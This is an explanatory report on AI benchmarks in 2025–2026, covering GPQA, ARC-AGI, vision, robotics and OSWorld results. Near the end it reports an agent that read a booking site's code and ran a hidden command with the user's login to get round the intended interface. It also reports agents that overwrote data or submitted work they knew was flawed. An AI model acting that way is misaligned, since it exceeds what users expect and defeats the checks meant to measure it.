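Some of the answers marked wrong are probably correct. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI systems for science, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research directly contradicted the official answer to about 29% of them. For example, the official answer to a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 was oganesson, an element of which physicists had made only a few atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid and not very inert.

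The way the organisers chose questions makes such mistakes more likely. They kept only questions that the leading models of 2024 had got wrong, and a question with a wrong answer key almost always passes that filter. Expert reviewers then looked at the remaining questions, but did not have to verify an explanation fully if this would take more than five minutes.

The exam's makers estimate that experts disagree with the key on about 15% of the public questions, and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. If the key were wrong on that entire 15%, a perfect solver would score about 85%, and roughly 20 of Fable 5.1's 35 missing points would be real failures. This estimate is rough because an expert who disagrees with the key can also be wrong, but disputed answers can't account for most of the gap.

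### Puzzles that need no specialist knowledge

The ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that ordinary people find easy and that a PhD doesn't help solve. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI*, the AI researcher François Chollet introduced the tests in 2019, in a paper that defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills on unknown tasks. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that Chollet co-founded in 2024 to run the tests, publishes some puzzles and keeps others private to reduce the chance that models have trained on them. Companies must agree not to keep the private puzzles when their models take the test. ARC Prize at first declined to test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's rules required the company to retain the data.

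In the first generation, ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids and has to produce the "after" for a new grid. In one puzzle, the "before" grids contain green outlines on a black background, and in the "after" grids yellow fills every area the green completely encloses. The solver has to infer this rule from the examples and get every cell right.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but combines several ideas in one puzzle. In one puzzle, a key at the top of the grid shows shapes with different numbers of holes in different colours. The solver has to count the holes in each uncoloured shape below and apply the matching colour, though no instruction mentions holes. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that people with no training solved every puzzle in the set, while OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025.

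The best entry in that year's ARC Prize competition reached 24% at 20 cents per puzzle. In December 2025 ARC Prize verified a score of 54% for a system from the company Poetiq, and IntuitionLabs reports that Claude Opus 4.6 then scored between 69% and 75%. GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November scores of 95.8% for GPT-6.2, 94.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 93.8% for Claude Fable 5.2. On these two generations of the test, the models answer directly with a grid and ARC Prize gives them no code or web search, so none of this rise comes from tools.

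Much smaller systems have caught up too. ARC Prize released the results of the 2026 competition on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the private puzzles, using an open-source system that runs offline (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). ARC-AGI-1 looks even more saturated. Ten entries on the results page have the same score, 98.5%, and they probably fail on the same one or two puzzles.

### Learning a game without instructions

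ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced grids with 135 small turn-based games. Players get no rules or stated goal, so they have to explore, work out what each action does, guess what counts as winning, and then plan. In one game, cd82, the player can rotate a container and pour paint from it, and has to discover that the aim is to match a target pattern. Another, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

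The score measures how many actions a player needs, compared with people meeting the game for the first time. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)<sup>2</sup>, with a maximum of 1

If the human figure is 20 actions, a model that takes 20 or fewer gets full marks, one that takes 40 gets 25%, and one that takes 200 gets 1%. Squaring the ratio of human to model actions penalizes a model that tries everything until something works. Later levels carry more weight. Only actions that change the game are counted, so thinking does not lower the score.

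The score depends heavily on the human baseline. According to The Decoder, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an easier one, the median among players who completed the level, drawn from tests on about 500 members of the public. If the second-best player took 14 actions and the median player 20, a model that took 20 would score 49% against the second-best player and 100% against the median. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

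At launch every frontier model scored below 1%, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. Six months later Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models learned to finish the games.

Astra's notes help explain how it did this. It kept track of each game in a compact shorthand, recording the coordinates of every control and the order in which to use them. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize also let it write code, and it built small programs for each game. For tu93 it started with a maze solver, then added a program for combat and another that predicted the patrols' movements, and checked these predictions against the game.

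### Two scores for the same model

ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses, the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The choice of harness can change a score by tens of points.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The Fable figures come from Mowshowitz. Faisal gives 81.2% for Fable on the standard harness, which would still put it first there.

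The dispute began in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and OpenAI investigated why. OpenAI found two causes in the standard harness. First, it discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again on every turn. Second, once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages.

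OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning between actions and using compaction to summarise old messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. ARC Prize later built the Provider Adapter, which does the same two things with whatever tools each company offers.

ARC Prize's results for Astra at different effort levels suggest how much lost memory had lowered the model's scores. On the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with no reasoning. Better handling of the game's history must account for much of the gain, because retained reasoning can't help a model that doesn't reason. The adapter also cut the cost at high effort from $40,705 to $18,817.

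OpenAI defends the adapter by saying that its models train with these settings, that customers use the models with them, and that the settings have nothing to do with puzzles. Another argument for the adapter is that ARC Prize aims to give people and AI systems the same test, and people remember their thinking from one move to the next.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it is identical for every company and contains all the information a player needs. The model has to decide for itself what to write down, which ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to do. ARC Prize also worries that some harnesses supply human insight. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. But the standard harness may not be neutral. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats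 Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, one point of contention was whether ARC Prize had used an older type of OpenAI connection that lacked features Claude's already had.

The adapter score is probably the better guide to whether a product can learn a new game, because customers get those features. It is no longer much use for ranking the leading models, since the four in the table are within 2.5 points of one another and ARC Prize runs each test once without averaging. The standard score still separates them, but it partly measures how well a model takes notes. The one clearly unfair comparison is between scores from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI's launch table for putting Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large gain.

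### The "AGI era"

Astra's launch revived an old argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a press briefing on 3 September with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *Welcome to the AGI era*). He also said that AGI had arrived in pieces and that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI model. The Next Web treated the ARC-AGI-3 score as the basis for this claim, but *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Brockman linked the new era to computer use.

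ARC Prize called Astra a step change but said it was not claiming the model was AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had warned that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action always has the same effect, which is rarely true outside a game.

The two organisations also define AGI differently. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra has shown this for one narrow family of skills. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and puzzle games are weak evidence of that. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. That was more than double Sol's 18.1%, but it is hard to reconcile with outperforming people at most jobs.

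ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that its tasks will require new ideas, whereas those in earlier versions could be solved with known ones.

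## Tests of visual perception

FrontierMath and GPQA questions are text, so a model could answer nearly all of them and still be unable to find the right button in a drawing program. Researchers test vision separately by having models point at things in a picture, read values from it, rebuild what it shows, or steer something through a scene. Scores on several of these tests rose steeply in 2026, but abilities remain uneven. GPT-6 Astra can click tiny buttons on a crowded screen, yet it struggles with robot tasks such as inserting tubes into a rack.

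### From pixels to tokens

A vision-language model usually starts with a vision encoder, a network that divides the picture into a grid of small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers. The encoder combines information across squares, so the numbers for each one also reflect its surroundings. The language model then receives the results as tokens, alongside the words of the question. Designs vary, and the leading companies publish few details of theirs. In several open models, one token covers a square 28 pixels wide.

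A screenshot can lose detail before it reaches the encoder. A 4K screen has about 8.3 million pixels, but 1,800 tokens, roughly the upper end for a screenshot in Anthropic's system, would cover about 1.4 million. The harness would have to shrink the picture to about 41% of its original width and height. A character 8 pixels wide would shrink to just over 3 pixels, and a 6 might then look just like an 8.

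Another reason precise positions are difficult is that the model writes the coordinates of a click as ordinary text, and they have to be finer than the grid of squares. A button may fill only a corner of a square, so knowing which square holds it isn't enough.

### Early failures on simple shapes

In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested four leading models on drawings of shapes that a child could describe. They asked how many times two lines crossed, whether two circles overlapped, which letter of a word was circled, and how many circles were in a figure like the Olympic logo. The models got 58% right on average, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 78%. When the researchers moved the shapes well apart, accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

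The researchers trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output and found that the output contained enough information to answer the questions, so lost detail could not fully explain the errors. In those models, much of the trouble came later, when the language model had to use that output.

ZeroBench, which Jonathan Roberts and colleagues released in 2025, was much harder. All 20 models they tested scored zero on its 100 main questions, although some models answered some of the easier sub-questions. The researchers had looked for questions that the models of the time would fail, so the zeros don't show how often a model misread an ordinary picture.

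Until recently leading models also had trouble reading an analogue clock or counting the objects in a picture, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*, published after Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026. Counting was still a weakness for Fable 5 in a 67-task test by Roboflow, a company that sells computer-vision tools. Roboflow's *Claude Fable 5 for Vision* (2026) reports that the model passed all 14 tasks on understanding objects and 15 of 19 on spatial relations, but only 3 of 10 on counting. Ten tasks is a small sample, but a model that could count correctly 60% of the time would pass three or fewer only about one time in twenty. Google's smaller and faster Gemini 3.5 Flash passed six more of the 67 tasks than Fable 5.

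### Pointing at small targets

To click on an item, an AI agent has to locate it on the screen as well as recognise it. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,581 screenshots, each paired with one instruction, such as "delete file or folder". The model has to give the position of the button, icon or menu item that the instruction refers to. People with at least five years' experience of programs such as Photoshop, AutoCAD, MATLAB and Excel took the screenshots during their normal work. At least two annotators checked that each instruction had exactly one correct target.

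An answer counts only if the point falls inside the box that the annotators drew around the target. If a model answers with a box, the centre of that box counts as its point. This strict scoring is reasonable because a click just outside a button does nothing or presses a neighbouring one.

Targets in ScreenSpot-Pro take up 0.07% of the screenshot on average, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot, an earlier test that used cropped parts of the screen. If a model converts a screenshot into 1,800 tokens, the average target covers the area of about 36 tokens in ScreenSpot and slightly more than one in ScreenSpot-Pro.

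In early 2025 the best model scored 18.9%. Li and colleagues found that models did much better when they searched a smaller area. One method starts with a guess, cuts the screenshot into quarters, and looks again at the quarter containing the guess. Each round quadruples the share of the picture the target covers, so a target that starts at 0.07% grows to 0.28%, then 1.12%, then about 4.5%. If the first guess is in the wrong quarter, later rounds can't find the target.

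A more elaborate method had GPT-4o suggest where to look, using its knowledge of how programs are laid out. A "new" button, for example, is usually near a "delete" button. A smaller model then searched those areas. The method raised the score from 18.9% to 48.1% without further training. By October 2025, *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) had reached 52.8% with a small model that narrowed its focus in steps and was trained on only about 18,500 examples.

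The frontier models of 2026 do far better, even without such help. OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both without tools, which presumably means they couldn't zoom in. It lists 87.3% for Claude Fable 5, although it tested Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. Astra missed about 115 of the 1,581 targets, and Sol missed about 365.

A 7.3% miss rate adds up over a long task. If a task needs *n* clicks on targets this hard, and each click has the same independent chance of missing, Astra's chance of hitting every target is 0.927<sup>*n*</sup>. The last column assumes that the agent notices any miss and tries once more, with the same chance of success.

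| Hard clicks in the task | GPT-5.6 Sol, one try each | GPT-6 Astra, one try each | GPT-6 Astra, one retry allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 27% | 68% | 97% |
| 10 | 7% | 47% | 95% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 22% | 90% |

These figures are a rough guide. The benchmark measures the share of targets that a model misses, and Astra may miss the same icons every time, in which case a second try wouldn't help. Some wrong clicks also do damage that a retry can't undo, such as deleting the wrong layer of a drawing. On the other hand, most buttons in everyday software are much bigger than the benchmark's targets, and real agents can often zoom in or use a keyboard shortcut. The large gap between the last two columns suggests that checking the screen after each click matters at least as much as clicking more accurately.

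### Reading charts

To read an unlabelled value from a chart, a model has to find a point on a curve, follow it across to the axis and estimate its position between two marks. The data company Surge AI tests this with Chartography, a set of questions about specialised charts such as wind roses, contour maps and the candlestick charts that traders use. Someone who works with the relevant kind of chart wrote each question, and several experts reviewed it. Many questions combine several readings or require the model to trace overlapping features, a harder version of the line-crossing problem from 2024.

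The best model scored 45% when Surge AI published the test. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model of that name scored 73.4% without tools, compared with 44.8% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 72.5% and GPT-6 Astra 71.0%. The leading companies' models therefore have similar scores, and all three still get more than a quarter of the questions wrong.

Models score higher on older chart tests. CharXiv has questions about 2,323 charts from scientific papers, some about basic elements such as labels and others that require reasoning across the chart. Mercor, a company that makes tests for AI models, extended it with a version whose questions are not public. Four models that had scored between 92% and 95% on the original scored about 83% on the new version. GPT-5.5 fell from 94.6% to 82.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 92.1% to 82.9%. The models may have seen some of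 the original questions in training, or the new questions may be harder. Small differences between models on the original test were a poor guide to which would do better on the new one.

Rebuilding a chart is a fuller test than answering a question about it, because a mistake anywhere in the copy can show up. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models lose about half their performance* describes a test in which 14 models from late 2025 wrote code to reproduce charts. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average score, 8.2, while GPT-5.1 scored 5.4. Even the best models did far worse on complicated charts.

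### Machine parts and printed music

*BenchCAD* (2026) applies the same idea to engineering, where engineers use computer-aided design (CAD) software to draw parts in three dimensions. The benchmark covers 106 families of industrial parts, such as twist drills made to a German standard, and represents each part as a short program in CadQuery, a programming library for 3D shapes. A simple program might draw a rectangle, give it thickness and cut a hole through it. In one of the four kinds of task, the model sees pictures of a part and has to write a program that produces it. In the other three, it answers questions about a part from pictures, answers questions from the code, or edits the code as instructed.

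OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 95.9% on BenchCAD and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.3%. It lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 84.3% but notes that the Claude scores come from a version of the test with three modifications, which makes that comparison less reliable. OpenAI does not say how much each of the four kinds of task contributes to its figure. Two of them use code instead of pictures, so the 95.9% does not measure vision alone.

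The test may also be getting too easy. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (2026), a newer test that includes engineering drawings, cites a BenchCAD 2.0 based on real engineering work. An engineering drawing is harder to read than a picture of a finished part in at least one way, because the solver has to combine several flat views and match each written dimension to the right edge.

The largest improvement was in reading printed music. OpenAI tested whether models could transcribe string quartets from the OpenScore collection, which includes digital versions of the sheet music to check against. A transcription's score is 1 minus the number of corrections it needs relative to the length of the music, so a perfect transcription scores 1. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84.

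Small errors in position matter unusually much when reading music, because a note's pitch depends on whether its head sits on a line or in the space next to it. On an A4 page scanned at 1,500 pixels high, with staves 6 millimetres tall, one step in pitch is less than 4 pixels. A quartet also has four staves that the reader must keep aligned. Sol's score suggests that its transcriptions were almost useless, while Astra's suggests that a musician could work from its transcriptions and correct them. OpenAI lists no scores for other companies' models, so it isn't clear how far ahead Astra is.

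### When the view changes

Every test so far uses a still picture, but a screen or a room can change between when the model sees it and when it acts. In the dental appointment example, a new email could arrive while the model is working out where to click, moving the inbox down a row so that the click opens the wrong message. The harness would report no error, because the click itself worked. Requesting several actions from one screenshot saves time but increases this risk, since the screenshot is older by the time of each later action.

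Long videos can contain too many frames for a model to process in full detail. At 1,000 tokens a frame and one frame a second, a video would fill a context window of 1 million tokens in under 17 minutes. Developers therefore use fewer tokens for each frame or skip frames, and a model can miss what happens in the skipped frames.

Slow reactions matter most with moving objects. In an Anthropic experiment with robot dogs, people steering by hand learned, with some practice, to nudge a beach ball back to its starting place, but Claude struggled to do this. The task requires quickly seeing that the ball is drifting and working out how to correct it. If a ball rolls at half a metre a second and a model takes four seconds to respond, the ball will have rolled two metres by then.

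### A game completed from screenshots

Turn-based games avoid this problem because they wait for the player. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots. In the game, the player explores towns and caves, talks to characters and fights battles by choosing moves from menus. Earlier Claude models had struggled even with extra tools. Fable 5 had no maps, navigation aids or data from inside the game, so it had to work out from the picture where its character was and whether the last button press had moved it.

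The run shows that the model could read a screen accurately enough to finish a very long game. Anthropic describes only one completed game and doesn't say how many attempts failed, so the run doesn't show how reliably the model could do this. There are also many written guides to FireRed online, so the model may have learned the route in training. But it still had to match that knowledge to the picture on the screen, which was difficult for earlier models even with help.

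### Robot arms

Controlling a robot arm from camera images requires accurate vision and movement. *RoboDojo* (2026) tests this in simulation and on real robots. The simulated part has 42 tasks. The original leaderboard, frozen in July 2026, compared 30 robot-control systems. Most were trained three times and tested 50 times per task after each training run.

General-purpose models were not designed to control robots. Earlier ones mostly gave high-level instructions to a separate robotics model, but GPT-6 Astra can directly set the gripper's exact positions, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. In September 2026 it briefly led the RoboDojo leaderboard, ahead of specialised systems such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5.

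Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains that Astra's lead depended on the mix of tasks. Astra did very well on tasks that require general knowledge more than dexterity, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, and poorly on tasks that need precise movement. The best specialised systems showed the opposite pattern. Adding a couple more precision tasks could have put another system first.

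Anthropic later ran the simulated tasks itself, with each model at its highest effort. Comparing the results with the same models' scores on Chartography suggests that reading a picture well and acting on it are fairly separate abilities.

| Model | Chartography, no tools | RoboDojo, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.4% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 72.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.0% | 29.8% |
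| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.4% | 39.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.8% | 27.6% |

Astra scores within 3 points of Fable 5.2 on charts but less than half as much on the robot tasks. It barely beats Fable 5.1 on the robot tasks, despite being far better at reading charts. A company testing its own model against a rival's may know better how to set up its own, so the size of Fable 5.2's lead needs independent confirmation.

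A newer test gave a different ranking. On 25 November 2026, Artificial Analysis released results for nine models controlling a simulated humanoid robot through code, while a separate program kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 out of 100, including partial credit, and Fable 5.2 came second with 57.5. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None put any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total. The robot got boxes onto a shelf only by pressing them between its palms. Moving through a room seems much easier for these models than handling the objects in it, but it is hard to tell how many of the failed grasps came from misjudging an object's position and how many from poor finger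 control.

### Better controls for the same model

The link between seeing and moving can itself cause failures. Robocurve, a start-up that tests AI models on real robots, had Astra use physical arms to stand three bottles upright, first with the original controls and then with modified ones. The modified controls let the model change the speed of movements and send several commands at once, without waiting for another response from the model after each one. Astra had the same allowance of model calls in both conditions. Laurente-Ticong gives the results:

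| | Original controls | Modified controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average AI cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

If the controls made no difference, all five failures would fall in the original group by chance only about 1.6% of the time. Most likely, Astra could already see the bottles well enough but was using most of its calls on small steps. Sending commands in groups let it move the arm more with each call, so it could finish before the allowance ran out. This would be riskier in a scene that changes by itself, because the arm carries out the later commands without Astra looking again, but bottles on a table stay where they are unless the arm knocks them.

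## Computer use in simulated desktops

Clicking a small button is one step in a task that may take dozens. To test whether an agent can finish the whole task, researchers give it control of a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software. The agent uses real programs there, and its mistakes do no lasting harm because the researchers can restore the machine to an earlier state.

Most of these tests follow the design that Xie, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *OSWorld* (2024). Its 369 tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, and use programs such as Chrome, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. A task works like this:

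1. A configuration file sets the starting state. It loads a saved copy of the machine, adds the files the task needs, and opens and arranges windows, so that the agent arrives in the middle of somebody's work.
2. The agent gets an instruction in everyday language, such as a request to delete the cookies that Amazon has stored in the browser.
3. The agent acts freely. It receives screenshots, an accessibility tree or both, and it can click, drag, scroll and type as a person would. It can also wait, declare the task finished or declare it impossible. Some tasks really are impossible, and the agent earns credit for those only by saying so.
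4. A script inspects the final state of the machine. For the cookie task, it reads the browser's stored cookies and checks whether any from Amazon remain.

Because the script checks only the final state, an agent can succeed through a menu, a keyboard shortcut or the command line. Some earlier benchmarks compared the agent's actions with a recording of one solution and marked down other correct ones. But a script checks only what its author thought of. If the cookie script checked only that Amazon's cookies were gone, an agent that wiped every cookie in the browser would pass.

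### From 12% to 86%

In 2024 the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks, while people completed 72.36%. On tasks that needed several applications, no model completed more than 6.57%. The models clicked in the wrong place, repeated actions that had not worked, and got stuck when an unexpected window appeared. The people were computer science students with basic computer skills who had not seen the tasks or used the programs before, so someone who uses LibreOffice every day would probably do better.

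Models passed the human baseline in early 2026. DevStyleR gives 47.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 75.0% for GPT-5.4, released in March. FoxxeLabs' *GPT-5.4 Becomes First AI to Surpass Human Computer Control Performance* called this the first score above the baseline, but LLM Stats lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 72.7%, also just above it. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 had 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 had 85.0%, according to R&D World (2026). Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official table as of August, gives Fable 5 86.0% when it works from screenshots alone. A system called Intelligence-Indeed Agent leads the full table, which has no such restriction, with 90.2%.

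Both the models and the test changed as scores rose from 12% to 86%. The later scores come from OSWorld-Verified, a July 2025 version that fixed more than 300 faults in the tasks, according to gentic.news. The human score is older than these corrections, so people might also score higher on the new version. The step limit has also risen. Xie and colleagues stopped each attempt after 15 steps, whereas Fable 5 had up to 100, and agents now take about 30 steps per task on average. But a higher limit would not have helped much in 2024, when models often failed to click the right button.

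### Longer work in OSWorld 2.0

The median OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes, and few office jobs are that short. In June 2026 XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind the benchmark, released OSWorld 2.0, with 108 workflows that would take a skilled person an estimated median of about 1.6 hours. Two annotators gave a time range for each task, and the researchers combined the midpoints. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task on OSWorld 2.0 at maximum effort, compared with about 30 on the original.

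The tasks also include more of the difficulties of office work. They use 31 purpose-built websites that imitate email, online banking, team chat and visa applications, because live websites change their layouts and block automated visitors. Each task has a consistent set of records about a fictional user, so the amounts in the emails match the bank statement unless the task calls for a conflict. In ten tasks, the situation changes while the agent is working, for example when a new message overrides an earlier rule. Six tasks test whether the agent stops to ask the user when it should. A language model plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts.

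Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. Scripts test most of them, and a language model judges the rest, such as whether an email suits its purpose. These judgments make up 11.5% of the total score. Before the release, two people completed every task, and frontier agents tried them to expose loopholes. For instance, if a task asks for the shortest walking route but only the stops are checked, an agent could pass with a driving route.

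### An expense claim in 493 steps

One task asks the agent to claim the costs of attending NeurIPS, an AI conference, and giving a talk at Stanford. The receipts are in the user's inbox, the charges are in a bank account, and an earlier expense report contains the user's details. XLANG Lab published the main steps of one attempt:

1. By step 9 the agent has read the reimbursement policy. It contains an account code for each type of expense, such as 10120 for conference airfare.
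2. At step 10 it opens the inbox, which holds the conference registration, the flight tickets and receipts for two Airbnb stays.
3. At step 102 it reads the receipt for four nights in Menlo Park. This lists $1,846.00 for the nights, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38. The amount the agent needs is the total, $2,353.99.
4. At step 139 it opens the earlier expense report to find the employee number and cost centre, which appear nowhere else.
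5. At step 249 it filters the bank transactions by travel and matches two flights and two stays with their receipts.
6. At step 274 it writes and runs a short program that assembles three documents to attach as evidence.
7. At step 290 it starts on the form, using the policy it read 281 steps earlier.
8. At step 492 it submits the report, with five expense lines and three attachments.

The attempt earned a partial score of 0.76. The agent had entered the wrong location for part of the daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. The website accepted the claim anyway, so the confirmation page and report number did not show that the claim was correct.

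An agent can make a mistake at nearly every stage. It might enter the price of the room instead of the total, or guess an account code instead of looking it up. It has to keep track of names, dates and amounts across five applications, and some of these may drop out of its context window before it reaches the form. A new email can arrive partway through and change what it should claim. If the records disagree, the agent should ask the user, but the form doesn't require it to.

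### Partial scores and finished tasks

Under binary completion, the expense claim counts as a failure. The two measures can differ greatly. If an agent has an independent 95% chance of passing each of a task's 27 checkpoints, its partial score would average 95%, but it would complete only about 25% of such tasks (0.95<sup>27</sup> ≈ 0.25).

Real errors are not independent, because agents do some tasks perfectly and others badly. In the June paper, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of tasks with a partial score of 54.8%, so the tasks it did not complete must have averaged about 43%. Which measure matters more depends on the work. A presentation that is three-quarters right may be a useful draft, but an expense claim that is three-quarters right will probably be rejected. Epoch AI charts binary completion for this benchmark, while the leaderboard site Steel.dev ranks systems by partial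 score because partial scores separate them more clearly.

Scores have risen quickly since June, but the newer results come from different versions of the test, and the August release changed some tasks and their grading. The table combines entries from Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, and Steel.dev. A dash means neither site gives a completion rate.

| System | Partial score | Completed in full | Conditions |
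|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | August release, with tasks and grading modified by Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, best entry | 77.7% | 44.3% | Release not stated |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Release not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | August release, offline subset |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.5% | – | August release, offline subset |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | – | August release, offline subset, best of three runs |
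| Claude Opus 5, Snorkel AI's own run | 68.3% | 31.4% | Release not stated |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 66.9% | 32.0% | August release |

The results for Claude Opus 5 show how much the test conditions matter. Besides the two entries in the table, Anthropic reports a partial score of 70.6%, averaged over five runs, and OpenAI's launch table for Astra gives Opus 5 70.2% on the offline subset. These four scores range from 68.3% to 77.7%, a wider spread than the gap between Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, so the table can't establish which company's model is best. It does show that reported completion rates have risen, from about a fifth of these tasks for the best agent in the June paper to between 28% and 44% for the later entries that give a rate.

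The limit on steps can also favour one model over another. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, GPT-5.5 completed 13% of tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% with 500 steps but only 4.6% with 150. GPT-5.5 sent several actions in each step, while Opus 4.7 sent one at a time, so it could do far less in 150 steps. When XLANG Lab let Opus 4.7 send actions in groups, its completion rate at 500 steps rose to 18.2%.

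### Why long tasks fail

Completion rates fell steeply as tasks got longer. The table shows the June results at each model's highest effort, with tasks grouped by how long they would take a person.

| Estimated human time | Number of tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
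| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% |

The groups are small, and 5% here is a single task. Agents also struggled with much of the short work, so length isn't the whole explanation. Of the tasks that would take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the five models compared (an average partial score above 70%), and 44% were hard (below 30%).

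XLANG Lab looked for what had gone wrong by reading through the agents' attempts. The agents could usually click, type and write code well enough. Their more serious problem was losing track of the task. They dropped requirements stated in the instruction, such as a file format or a naming rule, and forgot details they had found early on.

They also missed changes. In one task, an accountant's assistant has to fill in a purchase order form according to a manager's messages. While the agent works, the manager allows an exception for a camera, and later raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. An agent that read the messages only once, at the start, would fill in the form using outdated rules. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a row it should have left alone. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed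 one of the approvals.

When information was missing, weaker agents tended to carry on without it. In one visa task, the applicant needs to show $18,000, but the bank certificate provided is for only $12,000. Some agents submitted the incomplete application, while Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall and asked the user about it. In the published example, the agent then received a new certificate, saw that its account number and dates matched the old one and that it came from an oddly named hidden folder, and asked again before continuing.

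The agents were also weak at checking their work. The researchers sorted the agents' activity into categories such as reading the screen, working out how a tool behaves, and correcting mistakes. Recovering from and repairing errors made up less than 7% of each model's activity, even though the models in this part of the study completed at most 14% of tasks. They sometimes noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway.

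Some failures came from timing. On a hotel booking site, a pop-up kept moving around the page, so agents clicked where its close button had been in the last screenshot.

GPT-5.5 got round the pop-up by reading the website's code, finding a hidden command for opening the checkout page, and running it with the user's login. It got full marks, although the task was meant to test the use of the visible page. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct commands to software, compared with 37% for Opus 4.7. The two models bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their 216 combined attempts. This can be quick and harmless, but a person who asks for a room booking probably doesn't expect the assistant to look for hidden commands.

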